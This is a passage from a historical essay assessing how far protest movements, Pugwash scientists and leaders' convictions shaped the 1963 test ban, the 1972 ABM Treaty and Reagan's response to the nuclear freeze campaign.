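Other writers put more weight on what Reagan believed. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, in *Reagan's Secret War*, argue that he had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before 1982. If they are right, the protesters were urging him toward a goal he already had.

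Peterson agrees with part of this case, though he thinks both Reagan's historians and the freeze's veterans tell one-sided stories. He reports that in 1945 Reagan, then an actor, belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. As president, Reagan moved away from that position but kept the hope behind it. Peterson describes the build-up as part of Reagan's strategy, because Reagan believed that more weapons now could lead both countries to negotiate deep cuts later.

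Some of Reagan's public statements fit this account. On 16 March 1982 he told an audience in Oklahoma City that a freeze did not go far enough. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his "evil empire" speech a year later, he called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" and, minutes later, looked forward to the "total elimination" of the world's nuclear arsenals. But he spoke in Oklahoma City six days after Kennedy and Hatfield had introduced their resolution, when he had good reason to sound more ambitious than the freeze campaign. The evidence from 1945 predates that campaign, but many Americans favoured international control that year, and most of them did not work for it over the next four decades.

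The argument from strength and the argument from Reagan's convictions are also harder to reconcile than his admirers tend to assume. Krauthammer praised Reagan for understanding that the key to peace was who held the weapons and what they intended, not arms control. But Lettow and the Andersons describe a Reagan who cared a great deal about the weapons themselves. Conservatives split over this when he signed the INF Treaty. According to Boston Review, the Conservative Caucus bought full-page advertisements calling the treaty "appeasement", and the Senate Republican leader, Robert Dole, accused Reagan of forcing it on America's allies.

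Peterson's version can reconcile the two if American pressure explains why Soviet leaders offered concessions and Reagan's convictions explain why he accepted them. Strength alone would then not have been enough, because a president who shared Krauthammer's view of arms control might have built the same weapons, received the same offer and turned it down. American strength also explains less of the Soviet Union's behavior if Gorbachev was acting out of conviction when he proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons in January 1986.

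### The charge that Moscow ran the campaign

In October 1982 Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. On 11 November he said that "foreign agents" had helped to "instigate" the campaign. Wittner reports that when reporters challenged Reagan, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. Barron, one of the magazine's editors, had made the charge that year in *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*. He accepted that most people in the movement were patriotic and sensible, but claimed that others working for communism had manipulated it "to an amazing degree".

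The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, answered that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. But White House staff told Reagan, in a text in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Influence in the Peace Movement*, that the committee's report supported what he had said about Soviet attempts to influence the movement. They quoted Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, who had testified that officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had asked their contacts to report on peace meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. In January, Reagan's national security adviser repeated this testimony to him in a memorandum, *Soviet Influence in the Freeze Movement* (Clark, 1983).

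But the staff were defending a weaker claim than the one Reagan had made. O'Malley described attempts to influence the movement but said the KGB had not manipulated it "significantly", according to Time's *The KGB*. His most concrete example was the US Peace Council, a communist front group that helped to organise the New York rally of June 1982 and reportedly tried to steer criticism away from the Soviet Union. On 25 March 1983 the government released an FBI report concluding that Moscow did not "directly control or manipulate" the movement (The Michigan Daily's *Freeze movement not led by USSR* (1983)).

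Reagan also said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze, but Brezhnev's first such proposal of the period came in February 1981, ten months after Forsberg published the Call. Soviet agents tried to use a movement that Americans had started, but there is no good evidence that they had much success. The attempt suggests that Moscow thought Western protest could affect policy. Peterson writes that the Kremlin hoped demonstrators would make West European governments abandon the NATO missiles. That makes it harder to argue both that Moscow was behind the protests and that protest made no difference.

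### How to tell the accounts apart

Each account implies something about the order of events and about what officials wrote at the time.

| Claim | Expected timing | Expected documents |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze would have prevented cuts | Moscow refuses to give up the SS-20s until NATO deploys its own missiles | Soviet papers that treat a freeze as a satisfactory end point |
| The build-up and SDI forced Soviet concessions | Soviet positions soften after American spending and deployments rise | Politburo records that give the cost of competing as the reason |
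| Leaders' convictions produced the treaties | Reagan's interest in abolition predates the protests; Soviet policy changes with Gorbachev's arrival | Private letters and diaries; leaders overruling their advisers |
| Protest restrained governments | American positions soften when public and congressional pressure is high | Memoranda that cite protest, Congress or re-election as the reason |

When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, American military spending had been rising for years and NATO was deploying its missiles, so Western strength, a new Soviet leader, or both could explain the Soviet concessions that followed. Comparing Gorbachev with his predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, helps because they faced much of the same pressure. If pressure was enough, they should have begun to give way too, unless it needed several years to take effect.

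Timing is a stronger objection to the case for protest. Peterson argues that the freeze campaign had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign, and that Wittner gives it too much credit for later treaties. Wittner can answer that a president may find it hard to abandon a position he took under pressure, even after the pressure fades. To decide between them, historians need to know why officials adopted each negotiating position. The memoirs of Reagan and his aides are a poor guide, because by the time they wrote them, a lifelong wish to abolish nuclear weapons was a more flattering explanation than fear of losing votes.

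## What brought about the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Mass protest, private talks between scientists and public argument by experts preceded both the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the ABM Treaty of 1972. Their effects are easier to tell apart if we ask separately why governments signed when they did and why they agreed to those terms.

### Fallout and the demand for a test ban

The American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, code-named Bravo, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One of the Japanese fishermen exposed to its fallout died. According to von Hippel, roughly half of the radioactivity came down near the test site, and the rest rose into the stratosphere and settled around the world over the following years. This made testing a problem even for people who lived far from any test site. By the end of 1962, the total yield of all tests had passed 500 megatons,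 more than 30 times that of Bravo.

The public worried most about strontium-90, which takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows to milk, and then into children's bones and teeth. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers ran a survey that asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth so a laboratory could measure their strontium-90. Early results showed that levels had risen as testing increased. The survey measured exposure, so it could not show that any child would fall ill. But parents learned from it that fallout was inside children like their own, which was harder to dismiss than a reading from a distant monitoring station.

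The American chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov were more concerned about carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. They estimated that carbon-14 from the tests would eventually cause millions of genetic defects and cancers. These totals add up very small risks over many generations, so they depend heavily on the assumption that even tiny doses do some harm. Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition for a test ban and presented it to the United Nations in 1958. SANE, founded in 1957, made the same demand in newspaper advertisements. In November 1961 Women Strike for Peace organized demonstrations by women in dozens of American cities.

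The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had by then faced this pressure for years. They stopped testing in late 1958 and opened talks on a ban. The talks had produced no treaty when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Public alarm had helped bring the governments into negotiations, but it could not determine the terms they would accept.

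### Why the ban was partial

Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. An underground test produced only a tremor, and the tremor from a small test looked much like an earthquake, so the dispute over on-site inspections was about underground tests.

At a private Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists came up with a way to narrow the gap. British Pugwash describes their "black boxes" as sealed containers of instruments that would record tremors without an operator on site. With better recordings from inside the other's territory, each side would find fewer tremors suspicious and have less need to send inspectors. That December, Khrushchev took up the idea and offered Kennedy a few of these unmanned stations, along with two or three inspections a year.

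British Pugwash adds that the meeting influenced the treaty of 1963. This is harder to accept, because the boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the negotiators later decided to leave out of the ban.

The negotiators left the dispute over inspections unsolved partly because informal conversations with American officials had misled Khrushchev. The Soviet side had gathered from them that Washington would settle for about three inspections. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to accept that number and was angry when the Americans kept asking for about eight. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and movement leader who had helped found SANE, met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, and carried private messages between him and Kennedy. On the second visit, Cousins passed on Kennedy's assurance that the disagreement over numbers was an honest misunderstanding. He then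 urged Kennedy to make a fresh start, and on 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. Much of what historians know about these conversations comes from Cousins himself.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The United States and Britain had offered him such a ban, without inspections, in August 1962, but he had turned it down. This time the negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

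The treaty was most likely signed in 1963 because of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to show that they could agree on something. Khrushchev was also breaking openly with China in the summer of 1963, which gave him another reason to want better relations with the West. Neither the treaty's terms nor the fallout movement can explain the timing, because the same terms had been on offer a year earlier and the movement had been campaigning since the mid-1950s.

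The movement better explains the treaty's terms. People who feared fallout wanted nuclear tests in the atmosphere to stop, and a treaty could stop them without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union. Without public pressure, the governments might well have let the talks lapse after the quarrel over inspections. Von Hippel calls the agreement an environmental treaty, not an arms control treaty. Weapons designers kept testing underground, and a comprehensive ban was not ready for signature until 1996.

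### How a missile defence can speed up an arms race

The argument that led to the ABM Treaty was that a purely defensive weapon could make everyone less safe, which was harder to explain to the public than the danger of fallout. Suppose a government wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads would reach the other side, because it thinks this is enough to deter an attack. The government needs 100 warheads if the other side has no defence, but if the other side builds 100 interceptors, a cautious planner will assume that each one will stop a warhead and ask for 200.

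| | Warheads fired | Interceptors that work | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Defence works perfectly | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the interceptors fail | 200 | 50 | 150 |

At best, the defender spends money and gains nothing. If half the interceptors fail, more warheads land than if nobody had built the defence.

A missile defence can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and 200 interceptors, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's warheads on the ground. The victim could then fire back only 200, and the attacker's interceptors might stop them all. Without interceptors, those 200 warheads would land on the attacker, which should be enough to deter any government. Both governments can do this calculation, so when they have interceptors, each has a reason to fire first if war seems likely.

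American scientists pressed this argument on their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash meetings, using the interceptors around Moscow as their example. *Stopping Sentinel*, a history by von Hippel and the physicist Joel Primack, says these interceptors gave the Pentagon "an excuse" for its thousands of extra warheads. If so, the Pentagon might have built some of those warheads anyway.

### Bombs in the suburbs

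In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a missile defence of its own, called Sentinel. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought defending cities against the Soviet Union was not feasible at any price. He presented Sentinel as a limited defence against China, which did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States. *Stopping Sentinel* attributes the decision to the coming election, in which the Republicans were expected to accuse President Johnson of neglecting missile defence.

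Hans Bethe had long opposed such systems as a government adviser. When he saw that his side was losing the argument inside the administration, he decided to prepare scientists outside it for a public debate. He gave a lecture in June 1967, got the Pentagon's permission to add previously secret material, and spoke again that December at a scientific meeting where Richard Garwin also criticised the system. The publisher of Scientific American was in the audience and asked them for an article. It appeared in March 1968 and described cheap ways for an attacker to get past the defence. The article probably did more than any other document to turn scientists against Sentinel, but most of the public still took no interest.

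The Sentinel missile defence system provoked an outcry because of where the Army wanted to put the missiles. Its main interceptor, the Spartan, had a range of about 400 miles, so it did not need to be near a city. Yet eight of the first ten areas the Army chose to survey were near major cities. The only reason to put missiles there was to keep open the option of a much larger defence against the Soviet Union, which several senior Pentagon officials wanted. Daniel Fink, one of the two officials responsible, later said he "just didn't foresee" the outcry and would never have allowed those sites if he had.

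Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, was among the first to notice. He wrote to newspapers and city officials around the country, worked out the proposed locations and gave his findings to his congressman, who had them printed in the Congressional Record. In Seattle, the Army wanted to use an old base that the city had planned to turn into a park. The coalition against it ranged from the Audubon Society, a conservation group, to the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Senator Henry Jackson, one of the strongest supporters of missile defence, conceded that the Army might find another site. The Army then chose Bainbridge Island, a fashionable residential area, where residents also objected.

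Scientists had more influence in Chicago. In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, read in his local paper that the Army was considering missile sites in the western suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the subject for two weeks before going to the press. On 15 November two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites" appeared in Chicago, and people called Erskine all evening to ask how they could help.

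The suburb of Westchester held a meeting on 3 December. The Army declined to attend, saying that information about the sites was secret. Nearly 400 people came, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the missiles. The proposed site was the town dump, and one resident collecting signatures said, "We'd rather have the dump." The Army then moved its plans to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, and sent the general in charge of Sentinel to a meeting there to reassure people. He told them that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne scientists handed out maps of the 60 square miles that such an explosion would destroy, and quoted the government's weapons handbook, which said that accidents could happen. At the same meeting John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, admitted that Sentinel might grow into a defence against Soviet missiles.

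The scientists accepted that an accident was very unlikely. They argued that it might be no less likely than a missile attack on Chicago, and that residents should have a say in whether to run the risk. This is a fair defence, but most of the scientists considered the danger residents were responding to much smaller than the danger of the arms race.

In Reading, Massachusetts, more than 2,000 people came to hear the Army's case. A former Army research official who attended wrote to Foster the next morning that Congress might well have to cancel the system if the rest of the country felt the same way. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all opposed to missile defence. At the end of February 1969 the new Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on Sentinel. On 14 March President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect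 American missiles in thinly populated states.

Many of the scientists thought this victory meant little. They feared that Nixon had made an unnecessary system politically possible by moving the interceptors away from voters.

### The Senate and the bargaining chip

Opposition continued after the suburban sites were dropped. The crucial votes came on 6 August 1969, after months of debate. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* explains that Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart wanted to allow research on Safeguard but forbid its deployment. Senator Margaret Chase Smith would not vote for any money for Safeguard, so its opponents united behind her amendment, which allowed research only on other systems. The vote was 50–50 (Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). A tie defeats an amendment, so Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote against it was not needed, though many histories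 say that it saved Safeguard. Hart's amendment against deployment then lost by 49 to 51 (Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*).

It is hard to say how much of this resistance came from the argument about missile defence. Time reported that for many people the ABM had come to stand for a choice between civilian and military priorities, at a time of new scepticism towards the Pentagon. The Vietnam War probably turned some senators against Safeguard whom technical arguments alone could not have persuaded. But the technical criticism gave senators defensible reasons to oppose the system, and it became more effective as the administration asked for more.

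| Year | What the administration wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Two sites to protect missile fields in Montana and North Dakota | The Senate allowed them by the narrowest of margins |
| 1970 | A third site, and early work on five more | The Senate Armed Services Committee accepted two more missile-field sites and rejected four sites meant for defence against China |
| 1971 | The option of a site to defend Washington, D.C. | The same committee refused |

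By 1970 witnesses could point out that the Pentagon had answered none of their objections from the year before and that China had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. To save even the two extra sites, a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator said that expanding the system was essential to his talks with the Soviet Union. The administration won the main vote 52 to 47, a result that a White House diary in the Nixon Library (1970) calls better than expected.

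The telegram worked because many senators saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also hoped to trade it for limits on Soviet missiles. But in May 1969 Kissinger had told Nixon that a complete ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest". They wanted both a limited system and an agreement, and Congress was making the system harder to get.

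### The Soviet change of mind

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson wanted talks on limiting missile defences, but Kosygin said he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Signs of a Soviet reassessment appeared only in 1968 (Russian Life, 2007), and that July Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed them until November 1969.

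By then the Soviet government wanted strict limits. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviet delegates liked the idea and stuck to it. Laird worried that if this leaked, it would damage Safeguard in Congress. In 1971 Kissinger said, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA," using the abbreviation for the capital-only option.

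One of several possible reasons for the Soviet change is that the Moscow system had disappointed the Soviet leadership. The State Department's *Intelligence Memorandum* records that work had stopped on four of the system's sites, which left eight. The analysts thought the halt might be a pause for improvements. By August 1970 the CIA thought the Soviet leadership had probably recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system.

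The American missile defence programme may also have mattered. Johnson decided to deploy Sentinel after Kosygin's complaints at Glassboro and before the Soviet Union agreed to talks, and Soviet negotiators later expressed concern about Safeguard. This fits the claim that strength brings concessions, and the timing fits better than in many cases where that claim is made. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, adds that the two sides had reached rough equality in nuclear forces and that the arms race heavily burdened the Soviet economy. His own explanation gives an important role to the Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash.

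### What Pugwash contributed

The main evidence for that explanation comes from Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. At a conference in India in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. By his later account, he privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that same year. He said so publicly in 1969 at a conference in Sochi, a month before the official talks began. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics: The New Soviet Connection* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, later helped persuade their government.

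This account contains several separate claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The meetings produced a new policy idea | American scientists had already worked out the case against missile defence | None |
| The meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds | Millionshchikov's reversal, which two American scientists also described | Strong |
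| Those scientists would not have changed their minds otherwise | They had few other chances to talk to Americans, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading | Weak |
| The scientists changed their government's policy | They had access to leaders, who later used similar arguments, but there is almost no record of what they said | Weak |
| The meetings built trust | The scientists came to trust one another, but there is no sign that officials did | Strong for scientists, none for governments |
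| The resulting policy served both sides | The treaty improved relations but had little direct effect on arsenals | Weak |

Most of the persuading happened outside the large conferences. Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* gives more weight to smaller meetings, including those of a Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. There, American scientists could discuss the subject repeatedly with people who already knew them. They could also explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, which articles for American readers seldom did.

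The hardest claim to establish is that Soviet leaders listened. The best-known convert changed his mind in 1964, but after three years of access he had not persuaded the premier, Kosygin, who still rejected the argument against missile defence in June 1967. Later that year, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed openly about missile defence at a Pugwash conference, which attracted the leadership's attention. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. The timing of these events fits a change of policy in 1968.

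It is unclear whether the leaders needed persuading. If they had already decided that an effective defence was out of reach, they lost almost nothing by giving one up and gained an agreement they wanted for other reasons. If they still had hopes for the technology, they needed another reason to give it up, and the most plausible is the scientists' argument that defences were dangerous. Evangelista believes there was still considerable optimism. The cutbacks around Moscow suggest otherwise, though a government might also cut back an old system while hoping for a better one. On the available evidence, the two possibilities seem about equally likely.

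Even if the scientists did make the difference, the treaty needed more than Pugwash. Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defence from American officials, and the two governments still had to negotiate for three years. Historians study Pugwash and the ABM Treaty because the case looks like a success, so it can show how private talks succeed, but not how often they do. The companion agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles may have mattered more to the arms race, and there is little sign that Pugwash influenced it.

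In his 1972 report to the Academy of Sciences, Millionshchikov claimed much more. Evangelista's presentation lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the agreement on offensive missiles. The claim about the ABM Treaty fits what is known about Millionshchikov's own conversion, but that conversion is not evidence for the other five claims.

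### Who decided the terms of the ABM Treaty

The Soviet Union agreed to a minimal system in 1970, but the United States spent the next year trying to get more for itself. In March 1971 it proposed four sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union, which the Soviet delegates thought absurd. It later reduced its demand to three sites, then two. Kissinger admitted privately that August that he had "no military rationale" for the sites at missile fields. He said he was holding to them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

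His staff had told him in January that it was "highly unlikely" that Congress would pay for a nationwide defence, and that he might lose Safeguard altogether. They also reported that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. When the treaty was ready, Kissinger's office's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) repeated that the administration "could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances". Laird testified that he had accepted the treaty because he had reached the same conclusion after three and a half years of trying.

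Officials wrote the briefing notes to defend the treaty against hawks, so it suited them to say that they had given up nothing they could have kept. But people who wanted to keep the programme going had said much the same in private advice in January 1971. This is some of the best evidence that domestic opposition influenced a Cold War treaty.

The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two missile-defense sites, one at its capital and one at a missile field. The Soviet Union already had a site at its capital, and the United States was close to finishing one at a missile field in North Dakota. The terms reflected what each side had already built and what Congress refused to pay for. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 (U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). Neither side built its second site, and in 1974 they agreed to limit themselves to one each.

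Leaders had more control over the timing. The Soviet change of position made talks possible in 1968, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia postponed them. The talks then stalled over offensive weapons until May 1971, when Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed through a secret channel to negotiate a separate ABM treaty alongside a freeze on offensive missiles. Protesters had no part in any of this, and most probably did not know the channel existed.

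Those who think the American anti-missile programme served as a bargaining chip have a good argument against giving Congress all the credit for the 1972 treaty. If one more senator had voted for Smith's amendment in 1969, the United States would have entered the talks without a programme to trade, and the Soviet Union might have accepted fewer limits on its own. The opposition may therefore have done more good by narrowly losing than it would have done by winning. This argument is weaker if Soviet leaders had already lost faith in their own anti-missile system.

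The treaty also left most of the arms race unrestricted. The freeze on offensive missiles limited their number but not how many warheads each could carry. According to Kissinger's office, new multiple warheads would raise the total number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100. The Soviet stockpile also kept growing quickly.

### Whether scientists need an engaged public

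Von Hippel's claim that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged fits Sentinel well. *Stopping Sentinel*, the main history of the episode, is not independent support because he co-wrote it, but Laird's testimony and the documents Burr collected also support the claim. Johnson had overruled scientists who advised him privately. After the suburban protests, Congress took up the whole subject, and it kept listening to the same technical critics even when the missiles were no longer near people's homes.

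Advisers inside the government helped to stop two American missile defences, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, with little public involvement. They failed to stop another in 1967, when President Johnson was facing an election. This suggests that public involvement matters most when a politician stands to gain by ignoring the experts.

The claim also fits the Soviet Union poorly, since Soviet scientists had no protest movement behind them. Evangelista notes that popular activism encouraged restraint mainly in the United States, while Soviet leaders' respect for scientists gave them unusual access. This access did not guarantee success. Khrushchev ignored Sakharov's pleas for fewer high-yield tests, and Millionshchikov may have had more success only because Soviet leaders were already losing interest in missile defence.

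Engaged citizens also tend to take up the part of the scientists' message that affects them directly. After 1963 most people no longer had to worry about new American or Soviet fallout, so the scientists who wanted to end underground tests lost much of their audience. Nixon's decision to move the interceptors out of the suburbs could have ended the ABM dispute in the same way, but by then enough senators had begun to question whether the system would work at all.

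## Whether the freeze campaign changed Reagan's policy

Memos from 1982 show that Reagan's staff feared the freeze campaign and planned to win over its supporters. There is less evidence that they changed their arms control policy because of it, and much of that evidence suggests they were responding to Congress and the European allies. In 1971, a year before the ABM Treaty, Kissinger's staff wrote that Congress was very unlikely to pay for a nationwide missile defence. Reagan's staff left no document that ties a treaty to the freeze campaign so directly.

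### The order of events

According to Santese, the administration worried more about protest in Europe than at home until the end of 1981. The freeze campaign is therefore unlikely to have caused any decision the administration made before the spring of 1982.

| Date | Event | The freeze campaign at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan offers the "zero option" on missiles in Europe | The national press is ignoring it |
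| 17 April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war "cannot be won" | Congress has had a freeze resolution for five weeks |
| 9 May 1982 | Reagan sets out terms for talks on long-range weapons | The New York rally is a month away |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI | The House is debating a freeze |
| November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer, an exercise that rehearses nuclear war; ABC broadcasts *The Day After*; Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on missiles in Europe | The Senate has just rejected a freeze |
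| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union | Press coverage is falling |

Under the zero option, the United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, according to a file in the Reagan Library. Wittner reports in Boston Review that Reagan later wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe." On the night of the announcement, Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, told a European campaigner, "we got the idea from your banners." Former officials disagree about whether they expected Moscow to refuse, but they agree that European protest was a reason for the offer.

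The talks on these missiles are also a rough test of how much American protest mattered. In July 1982, a month after the New York rally, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, sketched a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would reduce its SS-20s. Peterson records that the White House studied the idea all summer and then refused anything short of the zero option. But in March 1983 it offered an interim deal that would let each side keep 300 warheads.

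The freeze campaign was strong on both dates, so it does not explain the difference. A better explanation is that NATO governments were due to accept the missiles at the end of 1983. Secretary of State George Shultz had warned Reagan in December 1982 that the allies could not withstand the political pressure unless Washington offered something reasonable. Protest did soften an American position, but it was mainly European protest acting through allied governments.

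### The White House memos of 1982

The White House began to treat the campaign as a serious problem in April 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in a memo that Maar found in the Reagan Library that the freeze might be "the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. On 22 April he asked Reagan's three senior aides for a coordinated effort before the November elections. He wanted Reagan to appear as a peacemaker, and he wanted officials to meet critics such as Billy Graham and the Catholic bishops instead of making enemies of them. The memo shows that Clark was alarmed, but he treated the policy as settled and asked how to persuade Americans that it was the best answer to their fears.

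Red Cavaney, who worked in the White House office that dealt with outside groups, wrote to Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, on 16 April. He warned that the freeze was likely to dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". He doubted that the White House could neutralise the movement and advised against deriding people whose views might rest on moral conviction. In a radio address the next day, Reagan told protesters that he was with them but again rejected a freeze (Reagan Library, 1982). Cavaney's memo probably came too late to shape the address, and Reagan had already said on 31 March that a nuclear war would have no winners. More likely, Cavaney and the speechwriters were responding to the same pressure.

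James Cicconi, an assistant to chief of staff James Baker, was the most explicit about co-optation. He argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement", but that with it, the administration would "win the propaganda battle". This was one aide's advice, but the White House did something similar when it backed the rival congressional resolution, which called for reductions first and a freeze afterwards.

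Baker put David Gergen, the communications director, in charge of public affairs and Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, in charge of policy. By late May they were chairing a Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues. McFarlane told Wittner he had ordered the officials in his interdepartmental group and their deputies to each make at least four public appearances within 30 days. According to Wittner, Gergen later recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the ...".

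Others in the White House wanted to divide the movement. An unsigned memo from December 1982 proposed stressing abortion, on which the Catholic bishops agreed with Reagan, to draw attention away from the bishops' views on nuclear weapons. Cavaney suggested recruiting evangelicals because he assumed that virtually all of them supported the administration, but most favoured a freeze.

Peterson concludes from these papers that the administration treated the freeze as a problem of domestic politics and never seriously considered it as policy. That is a fair reading, but most of the papers come from the files of people who worked in public relations and naturally wrote about it. Their files are good evidence of a plan to co-opt the movement but cannot show whether the officials who set negotiating positions were also making concessions to it.

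The best evidence that the freeze campaign changed Reagan's policy is the speech he gave at Eureka College, Illinois, on 9 May 1982, when he first set out terms for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Santese traces the speech to the first meeting of an interdepartmental group that the White House had created to counter the campaign. She argues that public opinion, Congress and the allies pushed Reagan into naming his terms before he had finished the build-up he considered necessary. He had announced the talks the previous autumn, so the campaign can have affected only their start date.

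Reagan conceded little in the terms he offered. He asked for much deeper cuts in Soviet forces than in American ones and left out bombers and air-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States led. The Arms Control Association describes the next two years of talks as fruitless. Protest probably hastened the offer, but it did not lead Reagan to propose terms that Moscow was likely to accept.

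Some conservatives still thought Reagan had given too much away. In July 1982 Terry Dolan, who chaired the National Conservative Political Action Committee, complained to Deaver that the peace movement "has co-opted the administration". Dolan exaggerated, since the weapons programmes were going ahead, but he was right that Reagan was now debating the subject his opponents had chosen.

### Whether SDI took the campaign's momentum

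Maar argues that SDI let the White House "steal the momentum" of the freeze campaign, and that the campaign may never have recovered from it. Some of the programme's supporters hoped for this. In July 1982 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation boasted that a satellite defence would turn the movement "inside out". Reagan announced SDI a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze. He said he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", only two weeks after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire.

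This evidence is weaker than it looks. Teller and Fossedal were promoting a programme, so they had good reason to present it as the answer to whatever worried the White House most. The announcement also surprised Shultz and some of Reagan's staff, so the whole interdepartmental group probably did not plan it. A few people close to Reagan could still have had the freeze in mind. Santese thinks the speech fits the group's guidelines so well that the domestic setting must have played some part, and Peterson also calls SDI partly a response to the freeze.

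The effect on the campaign is easier to check than the motive. The House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after the speech, and Wittner reports that support for a freeze was virtually the same in five polls from 1983 as in six from 1982. SDI therefore did not turn many people against the freeze, but it may have made the freeze seem less urgent. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters then began asking about SDI instead. But the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner, falling press coverage and the campaign's tougher demands to Congress all came in the same period. SDI probably contributed to the decline, but Maar's evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

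If Maar is right about the motive, the freeze campaign also helped bring about a weapons programme that it opposed. The campaign would then have made a difference to Reagan's policy, but hardly one that campaigners could call an achievement.

### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas. The film cost ABC about $7 million. The Pentagon refused to cooperate after its officials read the script.

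Reagan had seen a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and said that it "left me greatly depressed". Maar quotes these words but leaves out the next part, where Reagan wrote that his own reaction was "one of our having to do all we can to have a ..." and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The film upset him, but he took it as support for the policy he already had. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 20 November does not mention the broadcast, but this means little, since he had already seen the film.

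His staff handled the film much as they had handled the campaign. One memo listed 26 possible responses. According to Maar, the staff did not dispute the film's picture of nuclear war or tell people not to be afraid. Gergen wanted the public to ask how to prevent such a war and conclude that they should support Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction. Shultz gave an interview on ABC right after the film, and a friendly lobbying group held 110 press conferences the next morning.

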